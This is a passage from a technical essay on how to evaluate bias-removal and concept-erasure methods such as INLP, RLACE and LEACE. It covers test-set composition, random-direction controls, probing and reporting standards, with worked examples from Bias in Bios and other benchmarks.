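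Marks and colleagues used human judgement instead of balanced data to edit the classifier, but they still needed balanced data to test it. Without female professors and male nurses, they could not have calculated any of the figures in the table. Someone with a completely confounded dataset therefore still has to collect some examples of the missing groups. A hundred examples of each group would be enough to measure the classifier's accuracy on that group to within about ten percentage points.

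## Telling bias removal apart from changes in the data

Collecting examples of the missing groups makes a test possible, but it also changes the mix of examples in the test set. Many bias scores depend on that mix, so a score can improve even if the classifier relies on the attribute as much as before.

### One classifier, two test sets

In the earlier worked example, the original classifier of surgeons and nurses was right for 99.4% of the majority groups (male surgeons and female nurses) and 89.9% of the minority groups. Call these accuracies A and B. They stay the same on any test set drawn from the same four groups. Suppose profession and gender agree for a share κ of the test examples, and that both professions and both genders are equally common. Then

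- accuracy = κA + (1 − κ)B
- positive-rate gap = κ(2A − 1) − (1 − κ)(2B − 1)
- TPR gap = A − B.

The gaps are for the class "surgeon", men minus women. Only the TPR gap does not depend on κ.

| Classifier | Test set | Accuracy | Positive-rate gap | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90/10 | 98.5% | 81.0 points | 9.5 points |
| Original | Balanced | 94.7% | 9.5 points | 9.5 points |
| After erasure | 90/10 | 66.0% | 12.1 points | −37.5 points |
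| After erasure | Balanced | 81.0% | −37.5 points | −37.5 points |

Testing the unchanged classifier on the balanced set instead of the 90/10 set narrows its positive-rate gap from 81.0 to 9.5 points. Erasure narrows the gap to only 12.1 points on the 90/10 set, so by this score alone, changing the test set works better than erasure. The TPR gap shows that erasure turned a 9.5-point advantage for male surgeons into a 37.5-point disadvantage.

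The gender gap in precision, the share of "surgeon" predictions that are correct, even reverses between the two sets. The original classifier's precision is 98.9% for men and 94.5% for women on the 90/10 set, but 90.8% for men and 99.4% for women on the balanced set. Precision for men falls because the classifier mistakes one male nurse in ten for a surgeon, and male nurses make up five times as large a share of the balanced set as of the 90/10 set.

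### Scores that depend on the mix of examples

The same reversal occurs in real data. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, trained one classifier on *Bias in Bios* and tested it on the original test set and two balanced versions of it. They balanced one by repeating examples until every profession had as many men as women (oversampling), and the other by dropping examples (subsampling).

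| Measure | Original | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of TPR gaps over professions | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
| Correlation between precision gap and share of women | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Independence | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Separation | 2.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |

The last three measures are sums of Kullback–Leibler divergences, and zero is ideal for each. Independence compares the predictions for each gender with those for everyone. Separation does the same among people with the same true profession. Sufficiency compares the true professions of each gender with those of everyone, among people who received the same prediction.

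Balancing the test set hardly changed the TPR gaps, but it lowered bias as measured by independence by more than 90% and raised bias as measured by sufficiency almost fivefold. A researcher who reported only one of these two metrics could have shown a large change in bias just by balancing the test set. Separation can also change with a profession's gender mix, because it compares each gender with the profession's average prediction, which depends on that mix.

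Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets and several measures of performance on the task. Of the 36 papers on reducing gender bias that they reviewed, all but two used at most three such measures. Their advice suits a comparison of two classifiers, but estimating how many women a system will select still requires test data with the same proportions as the data it will be used on.

### What else resampling changes

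Sufficiency is 0.74 on one balanced test set and 9.15 on the other. Every profession is evenly split by gender in both sets, so gender balance cannot explain the difference, and resampling must have changed something else.

One candidate is the difference in class rates, meaning how common each profession is in the data. About 91% of the nurses in *Bias in Bios* are women, so subsampling keeps only 18% of the nurses, but it keeps 99% of the journalists, who are almost evenly split. Oversampling nearly doubles the nurses and leaves the number of journalists about the same. The ratio of nurses to journalists is about ten times higher in the oversampled set than in the subsampled one, so any score that averages over people gives nurses more weight in the oversampled set. In training data, making a class rarer also makes the classifier less likely to predict it.

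Changes in sample size can also affect the results. Suppose a fair classifier recognises 80% of both male and female surgeons. With 1,000 of each in the test set, chance alone produces a root mean square gap of 1.8 percentage points between the two measured rates. With 50 of each, the gap is 8 points. A smaller training set usually lowers accuracy, which a reader may wrongly blame on the removal method.

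Oversampling adds no new people. If each of ten male nurses appears ten times, a mistake on one of them counts as ten. The usual formula for the standard error then uses a sample size of 100 instead of 10, which makes the standard error about a third of what it should be. A network trained on such copies may also memorise them.

Finally, the TPR gap can change because the examples within a group become easier or harder to classify. Random selection within a group leaves its average difficulty unchanged, but adding examples from another source may not. If the added female surgeons have longer biographies that name their specialism, the TPR gap will shrink even though the classifier relies on gender as much as before.

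Changing the training data, unlike changing the test data, can alter what the classifier relies on. A real reduction in bias may therefore come from the new data rather than the removal method. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on Colored MNIST, ordinary training reached 34.6% accuracy on an unbiased test set when 0.5% of the training images broke the correlation between color and digit, 81.6% when 5% did, and 92.8% when 20% did. The best of eight debiasing methods added 32 points at 0.5%, but none beat ordinary training at 20%.

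### Fixing the test set and the sample size

The simplest control is to test the classifier before and after removal on the same examples, chosen before anyone fits the method. Using the same examples also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose two classifiers are each about 80% accurate, and on 5% of the examples one is right and the other is wrong. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1 percentage point if both are tested on the same 500 examples, and about 2.5 points if each is tested on a separate set of 500.

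Keeping the test set fixed does not make a score reliable if the score depends on the test set's composition. In the worked example, the positive-rate gap fell from 81.0 to 12.1 points on the same test set, while the TPR gap reversed direction. Evaluators also have to break the score down by group and report its sign.

If a method trains on a reduced dataset, the baseline should train on a random subset of the same size, with the same class rates but the original correlation. Any remaining difference then can't come from the amount of data, but it may still come from the variety of minority-group examples. A balanced set of 4,000 biographies contains 2,000 from the minority groups, while a 90/10 set of the same size contains 400, so the balanced set has five times as many different female surgeons and male nurses.

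### Balanced training data as a baseline

Fitting an eraser requires attribute labels, and anyone who also has task labels could use both to balance the training data instead. In the worked example, a least-squares classifier trained on balanced data gives the gender entry no weight and is 97.7% accurate in every group. Evaluations of an eraser should at least compare it with balancing the data.

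Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested data balancing on four standard datasets. They either dropped examples to cut every group to the size of the smallest, or sampled rare groups more often. They compared the results with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), a method from Sagawa and colleagues that gives more weight to groups with high losses. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

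| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Balanced by dropping examples | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Balanced by sampling rates | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Dropping examples worked well even though it kept only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images and 3.4% of CelebA. It was also about seven times faster than group DRO. The exception was MultiNLI, where few sentence pairs contain negation words, so the network has to learn to use other evidence anyway. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing this dataset discards too much data just to remove a mild correlation.

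The two ways of balancing can produce different classifiers. If a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, unregularised logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest margin. Giving some examples more weight does not move that boundary, but dropping examples can, by removing the points that determine it. The deep networks behaved similarly. With only weak regularisation, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points when balancing by sampling rates and by 1.5 points when dropping examples.

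How researchers choose a model's settings can matter as much as the training method. Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with attribute labels. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. This may partly explain why their ordinary network reached 85.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, while Sagawa and colleagues' network reached 60.0%, though the set-ups differ in other ways. A removal method tuned with attribute labels should therefore be compared with a baseline tuned with the same labels.

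A balanced baseline tests whether erasure is worth doing, but it cannot show whether the eraser removed the attribute or something else. It also does not help someone who cannot retrain the classifier.

### Removing random directions

To test whether the chosen directions matter, researchers remove the same number of random ones. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing*, where they used INLP to remove grammatical properties from BERT and measured how well it still predicted words, compared with 94% accuracy before removal. If random removal did as much damage, they concluded there was no evidence that BERT used the property.

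| Property | Directions removed, out of 768 | Accuracy after INLP | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

For parts of speech, the control provides convincing evidence that the directions matter. Elazar and colleagues concluded that dependency information was important, which may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because removing 738 random directions reproduces 94% of the loss.

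When a method removes only one direction, by contrast, the random control is too easy to beat. In d dimensions, the squared overlaps of a fixed unit vector with d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so its expected squared overlap with a random direction is 1/d. For BERT that is 0.13%. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared single concept directions with random ones in 472 combinations of concept and model. Removing the concept direction reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept by 66.3% on average, and the median effect was about 2,552 times that of a random direction. This ratio mostly reflects the number of dimensions, as the paper acknowledges about its random baseline.

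The number of random draws also limits how strong the evidence can be. With ten draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the concept direction outperforms all ten. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least 20 draws.

A random projection used as a control must remove as many dimensions as the method it is compared with. The part-of-speech experiment in *LEACE* used a random projection that removed 18 dimensions. That was a fair control for LEACE but not for INLP, which removed 20 times as many.

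A more demanding control also matches the variance removed. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) used one in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, a study unrelated to debiasing. They tried to identify which of 30 personas a chatbot had been given by finding similar representations. For Llama-3.1-8B, keeping only ten directions learned from the persona labels raised the AUROC from 0.771 to 0.909. Keeping the ten directions of greatest variance lowered it to 0.749, so the gain didn't come merely from using fewer dimensions. An analogous control for erasure would remove the directions of greatest variance, which carry at least as much variance as any other set of the same size but may also encode the attribute or information needed for the task.

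### Correlated information

Even if removing the chosen directions has more effect than removing random ones, this doesn't show that they contain only the attribute, because removing evidence about the task could have the same result. Elazar and colleagues therefore added a selectivity control, in which they gave BERT the correct value of the removed property as an extra input and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovered, the loss of that property could explain the original drop. Accuracy recovered for parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for dependencies, so for dependencies INLP had also removed other useful information.

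*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) applied both controls to INLP, Mean Projection and LEACE. Random removal harmed the main task more than INLP did in two of three cases, but never more than Mean Projection or LEACE did. Accuracy also recovered better after Mean Projection and LEACE than after INLP.

A recovery in accuracy is also ambiguous if the attribute predicts the task label. Giving a classifier someone's gender can restore accuracy simply because most surgeons in the data are men.

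Another control could be to shuffle the gender labels within each profession and fit the eraser to the shuffled labels. Shuffling preserves the correlation between label and profession but removes any other information the labels carry about the person. In the worked example, LEACE would then remove the whole difference between the average surgeon and the average nurse, so no linear predictor of profession could beat a constant guess. A large loss of accuracy can therefore come from the correlation alone.

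### A random control in a study of online profiles

*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) shows why the number of directions matters when comparing methods. The task was to predict whether answers on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites were rated helpful. The paper's method, H-SAL, adapts SAL to cases where attribute labels are missing. It finds the k directions in which an answer's representation covaries most with a representation of the author's written profile, then projects them out. This relies on profiles containing hints about attributes such as country and professional status.

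In the main comparison, H-SAL and the random control each removed 50 directions. SAL, which used the attribute labels, removed one direction per attribute value, so two for reputation and five for groups of similar display names. H-SAL and SAL therefore differ in the number of directions removed, but an appendix provides comparisons with equal numbers. The table shows TPR gaps in percentage points, averaged over four sites and three language models.

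| Method | Directions removed | Reputation | Display name |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| Random | 5 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| Random | 50 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| SAL | 2 or 5 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| SAL | 50 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| H-SAL | 5 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| H-SAL | 50 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Removing random directions had little effect, so the profile directions matter. For display names, H-SAL's advantage over SAL shrinks from 1.6 points in the main comparison to 0.4 when both remove 50 directions. For reputation, removing five H-SAL directions has less effect than removing two SAL directions. Much of H-SAL's apparent advantage therefore comes from removing more directions. The comparison at 50 directions is also imperfect, because the labels determine at most five of SAL's directions and the rest are arbitrary.

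Averaging over language models also hides differences in how the control, random removal, affects each model. Fifty directions are 6.5% of BERT's 768 dimensions but 1.2% of the 4,096 in the larger Llama and Mistral models. For reputation on the programming site Stack Overflow, random removal lowered BERT's gap by 22%, from 6.3 to 4.9 points, but lowered the gaps of Llama and Mistral by only 6–8%.

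The gender results are too noisy to support a conclusion. On the site SuperUser, the test set had 376 answers, and H-SAL reduced the gap from 11.6 to 10.4 points. The 95% intervals, averaged over the three models, were 4.7–22.3 and 4.2–21.5. On Stack Overflow, the original gap was 0.3 points, but its interval of 0.5–6.6 excluded that value. This can happen because the gap cannot be negative, so random variation pushes it upwards.

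One result suggests that the data or the set-up changed unintentionally. When SAL removed 50 directions for gender, accuracy on Stack Overflow rose from 56.7% to 65.8%. Removing directions can reduce overfitting, but it cannot give a linear classifier new information, and removing 50 random directions lowered accuracy slightly. The paper does not explain the rise.

### Testing on a clean classifier

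Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any removal method the way they tested INLP, on a frozen classifier trained only on examples with one attribute value. An eraser fitted on the confounded data should not change that classifier's accuracy in any group.

In the worked example, the clean classifier uses only the profession entry and is 97.7% accurate in every group. After LEACE, the same frozen classifier is 62.3% accurate in the majority groups and 99.8% accurate in the minority groups, so LEACE fails the check. TC-LEACE passes because it leaves the profession entry unchanged.

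If the clean classifier were trained only on the men in this dataset, 90% of its examples would be surgeons. A logistic regression on the profession entry would then lean towards "surgeon", correctly classifying 99.5% of surgeons but only 92.7% of nurses. Balancing the professions before training avoids this.

Training on one attribute value also doesn't guarantee that the classifier ignores the attribute. If the training data contained only men, and the gender entry were exactly the same for every man, any weight on that entry would add the same constant to every man's score. We could not detect that weight from the training data, but it would shift the scores of all women. It is therefore worth testing the classifier on both genders before concluding that it ignores gender.

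This check can reveal damage, but an eraser that does nothing passes it perfectly, so one also has to show that the eraser reduces reliance on the attribute in a classifier that used it.

### The spuriousness score

For that second purpose, Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score, which compares a classifier f with a clean one on the minority groups:

ψ(f) = |1 − Acc_f(minority) / Acc_clean(minority)|.

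A score of zero means the two are equally accurate there. On the artificial texts, the score correlated at 0.83 with the effect of changing a text's length on the predictions.

The worked example shows a weakness in the score. Erasure lowers the score by about three quarters, from |1 − 89.9/97.7| = 0.08 to |1 − 99.8/97.7| = 0.02, although the TPR gap has reversed and become four times as large.

The absolute value hides the direction of the change, and the score leaves out the majority groups, where the damage occurred. Overcorrection can barely affect the score anyway, because accuracy in the minority groups cannot rise above 100%. Removing the absolute value and calculating the same ratio for the majority groups solves the problem. After erasure, the signed score for the minority groups falls from 0.08 to −0.02, and the score for the majority groups rises from −0.02 to 0.36, which clearly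 shows the failure.

### Probing within each task label

The remaining control tests the representation itself. When a probe is trained on surgeons and nurses together, its results depend on the mix of the test set. In the worked example, women score higher on average than men in the same profession on the single number left after erasure. Ranking people by this number, with high scores taken to mean "woman", gives an AUROC of 0.45 on the 90/10 set, slightly worse than chance. (The 0.55 given earlier is for the reverse ranking.) On a balanced set, the same ranking gives 0.81. Within each profession, the AUROC is 0.96 on both sets, because changing the proportion of men and women in a profession does not change how well the score separates them.

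He and colleagues combine the results for the separate labels into a conditional AUROC:

AUC_cond = Σ v_w · AUC(Z | W = w), summed over the labels w.

The weight v_w is proportional to the number of pairs that can be formed from one person with the attribute and one without it, both with label w. These weights can give a small group a large influence on the score. In the chest X-rays, only 170 of the 16,041 images without a pneumothorax show a chest tube, yet the label "no pneumothorax" would receive 53% of the weight if one calculated the score over the whole dataset. The average can also obscure a strong result for one label when the result for another is weak, so each label's score should appear alongside the average.

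As with any probe, a score of 0.5 on new people shows only that the kinds of probe tried failed to predict the attribute, and a high score does not show that the classifier uses it.

The probing data should also come from the task itself. Orgad and Belinkov compared classifiers trained in different ways on *Bias in Bios*, using a probe to measure how much gender information each classifier's representations contained. When they probed the biographies, this measure explained 57% of the variation in the classifiers' sufficiency scores, compared with 2.5% when they probed sentences from Winobias, a dataset for testing how systems interpret pronouns.

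## How results have been reported and how to read them

Published studies rarely include all of these controls, so readers usually have to judge a removal method from a few summary scores, which is hard. For example, readers cannot safely rank most of the published results on *Bias in Bios* against each other, even though researchers have tested INLP, RLACE, LEACE, SPLINCE and several nonlinear methods on its biographies, often with the same encoder and the same measure of bias.

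### INLP's results in 2020

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to three representations of 393,423 biographies: word counts, sums of FastText word vectors, and BERT's output. They then retrained the last layer and tested it on a quarter of the data. The last column of the table gives the correlation between a profession's TPR gap and its share of women.

| Representation | Rounds of INLP | Accuracy | RMS gap | Correlation |
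|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 | 0.894 → 0.670 |
| FastText | 150 | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.896 → 0.425 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 | 0.883 → 0.470 |

The RMS gap fell by 39–52%, a large improvement, but accuracy with word counts also rose by 1.9 points. A projection adds no information, so the rise must come from the training, perhaps from less overfitting. Part of the fall in the gap may have the same cause. Removing 100 random directions would have tested this.

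The correlations ignore scale, so they would not change if every gap halved. For word counts, the correlation fell from 0.894 to 0.670. The paper reports this as a 33.4% decrease, but it is 25%. The larger figure comes from dividing by the value after removal instead of the value before. Ravfogel and colleagues also compare their 0.425 for FastText with the 0.71 that De-Arteaga and colleagues obtained by deleting names and pronouns. The two figures come from different classifiers as well as different debiasing methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of INLP.

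Ravfogel and colleagues reported a gender probe's accuracy for GloVe but not for the biographies. Their results for the biographies show that the gap shrank, but not whether a linear probe could still predict gender.

### INLP and RLACE in 2022

Two years later, Ravfogel and colleagues filled that gap when they compared INLP with RLACE. They used both a frozen BERT and one fine-tuned to predict professions, and again retrained the last layer after each removal. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

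| Encoder | Removal | Gender probe | Profession accuracy | RMS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | None | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| Frozen | INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| Frozen | INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| Frozen | RLACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| Frozen | RLACE, 100 directions | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 96.9% | 85.1% | 0.123 |
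| Fine-tuned | INLP, 100 directions | 53.0% | 85.0% | 0.113 |
| Fine-tuned | RLACE, 1 direction | 54.6% | 85.1% | 0.117 |

With the frozen encoder, RLACE offers the better trade-off. Removing one RLACE direction narrowed the gap by 0.036 with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing 100 INLP directions narrowed it by 0.010 more than that but lowered accuracy by seven points. This comparison is sound because all the frozen-encoder rows share the same data, encoder and starting point.

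INLP's results differ between the two papers. In 2020 it lowered the gap for frozen BERT from 0.184 to 0.095 (48%), and in 2022 from 0.145 to 0.099 (32%). Both papers used the same training, development and test split. However, in 2022 the researchers first compressed the representations to 300 dimensions, so the 300 rounds used in the earlier experiment would have left nothing. Their description of INLP also omits the earlier refinement of training each probe on a single profession. Either difference could explain the weaker result.

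### Why the papers cannot be ranked

Later papers changed more of the set-up. The table covers the main biography experiment in each paper.

| | INLP, 2020 | RLACE, 2022 | LEACE, 2023 | SPLINCE, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | All 28 professions | All 28 professions | All 28 professions | Professor or not |
| BERT encoder | Frozen | Frozen and fine-tuned | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
| Last layer | Refitted | Refitted | Original and refitted | Refitted with a weight penalty |
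| Test set | Natural | Natural | Natural | Gender and label uncorrelated |
| Runs | None stated | 5 | None stated | 3 |
| Measure of bias | RMS gap | RMS gap | RMS gap | Worst-group accuracy |

The papers that introduced LEACE, INLP and RLACE report lowest gaps of 0.084, 0.095 and 0.102 respectively with frozen BERT, but these figures do not seem directly comparable. The *LEACE* figure appears to come from the original last layer, while the other two come from refitted layers. With a refitted layer, LEACE's gap was 0.158, which would rank it last rather than first.

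The papers also report different RMS gaps for frozen BERT before any removal: 0.145 in the RLACE paper, 0.184 in the INLP paper and 0.198 in the LEACE paper. This spread of 0.053 is larger than the effect of removing one RLACE direction. Possible causes include the compression to 300 dimensions and the way each team trained its profession classifier.

Percentage reductions are also hard to compare between papers. With a refitted classifier, LEACE reduced the gap by 20% in its own paper and by 34% in experiments by Mogharabin and colleagues. Since one method's results can vary this much, a similar difference between two methods tested in separate papers is weak evidence that either is better. Anyone proposing a new method therefore has to rerun the old ones under the same conditions, as Ravfogel and colleagues did with INLP.

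We cannot place SPLINCE in this ranking because a worst-group accuracy for professors does not measure the RMS gap over 28 professions. Holsteg and colleagues reasonably chose a two-class task with an adjustable correlation to see how the methods' side effects grow as the correlation increases.

### When hiding gender does not narrow the gap

The results for the fine-tuned encoder also show why a gender probe cannot replace a fairness measure. Removing one RLACE direction lowered the probe's accuracy from 96.9% to 54.6%, but the RMS gap fell only from 0.123 to 0.117. Each gap had a standard deviation of 0.011 over five runs. If the two sets of runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.007, slightly more than the difference of 0.006.

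The before and after results were probably not independent, because the researchers seem to have tested the same fine-tuned model before and after removal in each run. The gap may therefore have fallen by a small but consistent amount, which the separate standard deviations would hide. Publishing the five before-and-after differences would have shown whether it did.

Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the connection between predicting gender and the TPR gap is unclear and needs further study. Their results with adversarial training support this conclusion. During training, each adversary's accuracy at predicting gender fell below 55%, which researchers commonly take as success. New probes then predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy, and the RMS gaps, 0.124 and 0.128, were no better than those of models trained without an adversary.

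The problem matters for newer work because Simai and colleagues present their main result on the biographies as a plot of gender accuracy against profession accuracy. The plot suits their goal of stopping nonlinear classifiers from recovering gender, but it cannot show whether men and women in the same profession have more equal chances of being classified correctly.

### Word embeddings that passed their own test

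A similar problem arose earlier in work on word embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by how far its vector extends along the direction from "she" to "he". Removing the component along that direction from the vector for "nurse" sets this measure to zero by construction, even if the rest of the vector still carries information about gender. Gonen and Goldberg examined two debiasing methods whose published results looked convincing, and argued that the methods mostly hid the bias, since it could still be detected from the distances between words.

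The INLP paper contains a direct reply, in which Ravfogel and colleagues reran Gonen and Goldberg's diagnostic tests on GloVe.

- **Clusters.** They sorted the most male-biased and most female-biased words into two clusters by distance. Before INLP, the clusters matched gender perfectly. Afterwards, a score of their agreement fell from 100% to 0.31%.
- **Associations.** They tested whether men's and women's names lay closer to words for careers or family, mathematics or art, and science or art. After INLP, none of the three associations was statistically significant.
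- **Neighbours.** For each profession, they counted how many of its 100 nearest words had originally been biased towards one gender. The correlation between this count and the profession's original bias fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

INLP therefore deals well with the objection about clusters, but much of the bias among neighbours remains. Ravfogel and colleagues argue that this needn't be a fault, because "chemist" should stay close to other scientific words, and the test will still count it as male-biased if those words were originally biased towards men. That is a fair criticism of the measure, but some of the remaining correlation could still be real bias. Separating real bias from similarity of topic would require words from the same field with different gender associations.

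A loss of statistical significance can also exaggerate success. In 2022, Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the association tests after removing a single direction with RLACE. The p-values rose from below 0.001 to 0.062–0.073, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. But the effect sizes fell only from 1.57–1.69 to 0.77–0.80, so about half of each association remained.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that INLP did better than Mean Projection on the association tests, but that most of its effects appeared after gender was already linearly guarded. They conclude that INLP's additional rounds probably do not remove subtler kinds of bias, which fits their earlier finding that removing random directions also changes the embeddings' scores.

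### Scores that the procedure guarantees

A probe that scores at chance on the data used to fit the eraser is even weaker evidence. LEACE guarantees this result, and He and colleagues obtained it for every pair of attributes in their face photographs, even though they found leakage on new people. Checking for this result can reveal a programming error, but it provides no evidence about new data.

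Choosing when to stop the search can also favour a good score. RLACE's search doesn't settle smoothly on a solution. In the GloVe experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues paused it after every 1,000 batches, trained a new gender classifier and recorded its loss. They kept the projection that gave the highest loss, and used the same rule for the biographies.

Choosing settings this way is legitimate, because RLACE needs gender labels anyway and the final scores come from separate test data. But it favors settings where the gender probe fails, so the probe's accuracy is the score most likely to look good. The TPR gap played no part in the choice, so it is a more independent measure. The rule would be unfair in a comparison with a method tuned without attribute labels, because Idrissi and colleagues found that choosing settings with such labels can itself raise worst-group accuracy considerably.

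### One score without the others

The Twitter experiment in the INLP paper shows how much a single score can leave out. Ravfogel and colleagues predicted the sentiment of tweets and varied the share of positive tweets written in African American English. They changed the share among negative tweets in the opposite direction, so when 80% of the positive tweets were in African American English, dialect strongly predicted sentiment.

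| Share of positive tweets in the dialect | Accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% → 75% | 0.19 → 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% → 74% | 0.29 → 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% → 66% | 0.38 → 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% → 67% | 0.45 → 0.15 |

INLP narrowed the gap most at 80%, by two thirds, but accuracy also fell by 17 points. Some of that loss is harmless, because the original classifier could use the dialect as a cue. At 50%, where the dialect was useless as a cue, the original classifier still reached 76%. A classifier that ignored the dialect should do about as well at 80%, but accuracy after INLP was only 67%. That shortfall of about nine points probably comes from losing real evidence about sentiment. Without that evidence, a classifier guesses more often, which also narrows the gap.

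Ravfogel and colleagues reported both scores and acknowledged the loss of accuracy. They also noted that more rounds of INLP shrink the gap but lower accuracy, so a single row of results shows only one of many possible settings. Plotting accuracy against the gap for every number of rounds would show whether another method offers a better trade-off or just a different one.

### Test sets, runs and labels such as "real-world"

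An improvement may also depend on a test set that the researchers built. SPLINCE's advantage on the biographies appeared when gender and profession were strongly correlated in the training set and uncorrelated in the test set. With the full dataset and all 28 professions, it was no more accurate than LEACE after retraining. Holsteg and colleagues explain that they used an uncorrelated test set to measure how much task information each projection preserved, which is a sound purpose. They limit their claim to strong correlations in the conclusion, but in the abstract they write only that SPLINCE outperforms other methods on benchmarks such as *Bias in Bios*.

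Chance can affect results considerably when there are few runs. Holsteg and colleagues averaged the biography results over three runs and plotted 95% confidence intervals. A 95% interval from three runs has to extend 4.3 standard errors on each side of the mean, compared with 1.96 for a large number of runs, because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. A paper should therefore state how it calculated the interval.

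Reporting the best run favors methods whose results vary more. If results follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The best-of-five comparison by Simai and colleagues could therefore make an unstable method look better than it is, even though they treated all the methods alike.

Descriptions of the data can mislead as well. Kuang and colleagues point out that earlier papers called semi-synthetic datasets "real-world", although researchers had set the correlations themselves. Waterbirds, for example, combines real photographs of birds and backgrounds, but researchers chose how often each kind of bird appears with each background. Holsteg and colleagues call their classification setting realistic, although they set the correlation by resampling. Even Kuang and colleagues tested methods for real-world bias partly on coloured digits,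 with a distribution modelled on real data. It is clearer to say which parts of a dataset researchers found and which they constructed.

### Benchmarks that disagree about the best method

Even a careful result on one dataset may not carry over to another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that benchmarks for spurious correlations give substantially conflicting results, and that the best methods on one can perform poorly on another. They set out three requirements for a valid benchmark, and concluded that some benchmarks don't measure performance meaningfully and that several methods aren't robust enough for widespread use.

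In the tests of JSE described earlier, for example, LEACE had the best worst-group accuracy of any method on MultiNLI but did worse than no removal on Waterbirds. An average over the two datasets would hide this.

Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to choose the method that performs best on the benchmark most similar to their own problem. For a classifier of professions, the full set of biographies is a closer match than waterbirds or a professor task in which gender and label agree in 90% of examples. The strength of the correlation, the rarity of the attribute and the treatment of the last layer all affect the match.

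This advice is most useful for narrowing the options. Someone who knows a problem well enough to judge which benchmark resembles it can often collect a few hundred labelled examples from the problem itself. Testing on those examples removes the need for a similar benchmark, though the results will be imprecise for small groups.

### Plans made in advance and errors corrected in public

Researchers who try many combinations of datasets, attributes and scores will find some favourable results by chance. In their study of photographs of faces, He and colleagues guarded against this by exploring the data and forming their hypotheses using only 20% of the people. They then fixed the attribute pairs to test, the hypotheses and the criteria for success before looking at the other 80%, which they used for the main experiment. One criterion was that leakage had to exceed the level their attack would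 produce by chance, which they estimated by shuffling labels.

The researchers had predicted that TC-LEACE would reduce a specific part of the accuracy loss that LEACE causes. The p-values for the four encoders were 0.014–0.039, which would have counted as significant if each had been the only test. After correction for the 12 planned tests, they rose to 0.056–0.109, and the researchers reported that the hypothesis was not supported. They also disclosed that only 356 of the 1,000 resamples they drew to estimate the uncertainty were usable for this test.

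The plan has limits. The researchers acknowledge that they had no sealed set for the chest X-rays, and some of their hypotheses came from exploring the same images. Their confidence intervals also leave out the variation that comes from retraining the probes. But readers can tell the results that tested a prediction from those that prompted one, which makes the successes more credible.

Good practice also includes correcting mistakes openly. The person who ran the informal GPT-2 experiment described earlier had swapped the titles of two plots, so the original write-up said that the direction that mattered most in GPT-2 was the one that separated the two genders most clearly. It was actually the one along which the representations changed most.

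The experimenter found the error while running more tests, some of which readers had suggested. The experimenter announced it at the top of the write-up and kept the old wording visible beside the new. The experimenter also made clear that one conclusion still held, namely that a classifier's weights were a poor guide to the direction that mattered. Readers could check this because the code was public.

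### What to include when reporting results

A reader needs the following information to interpret a result and compare it with others:

- the task and number of classes, the encoder, whether it was frozen or fine-tuned, and any compression of the representations
- whether the last layer was kept or refitted, with what weight penalty, and preferably the results for both options
- the number of examples in every group of the training, validation and test data, and which correlations the researchers created
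- which labels they used to choose settings and stopping points, and whether the baselines had the same labels
- accuracy for every group and the signed gap for every class, before and after removal, alongside any summary score
- the accuracy of newly trained probes on new examples, overall and within each task label, next to the accuracy of a constant guess
- the number of runs and the spread of the before-and-after differences, rather than only the best run
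- the results of the controls, including unfavourable ones, and which analyses were planned in advance
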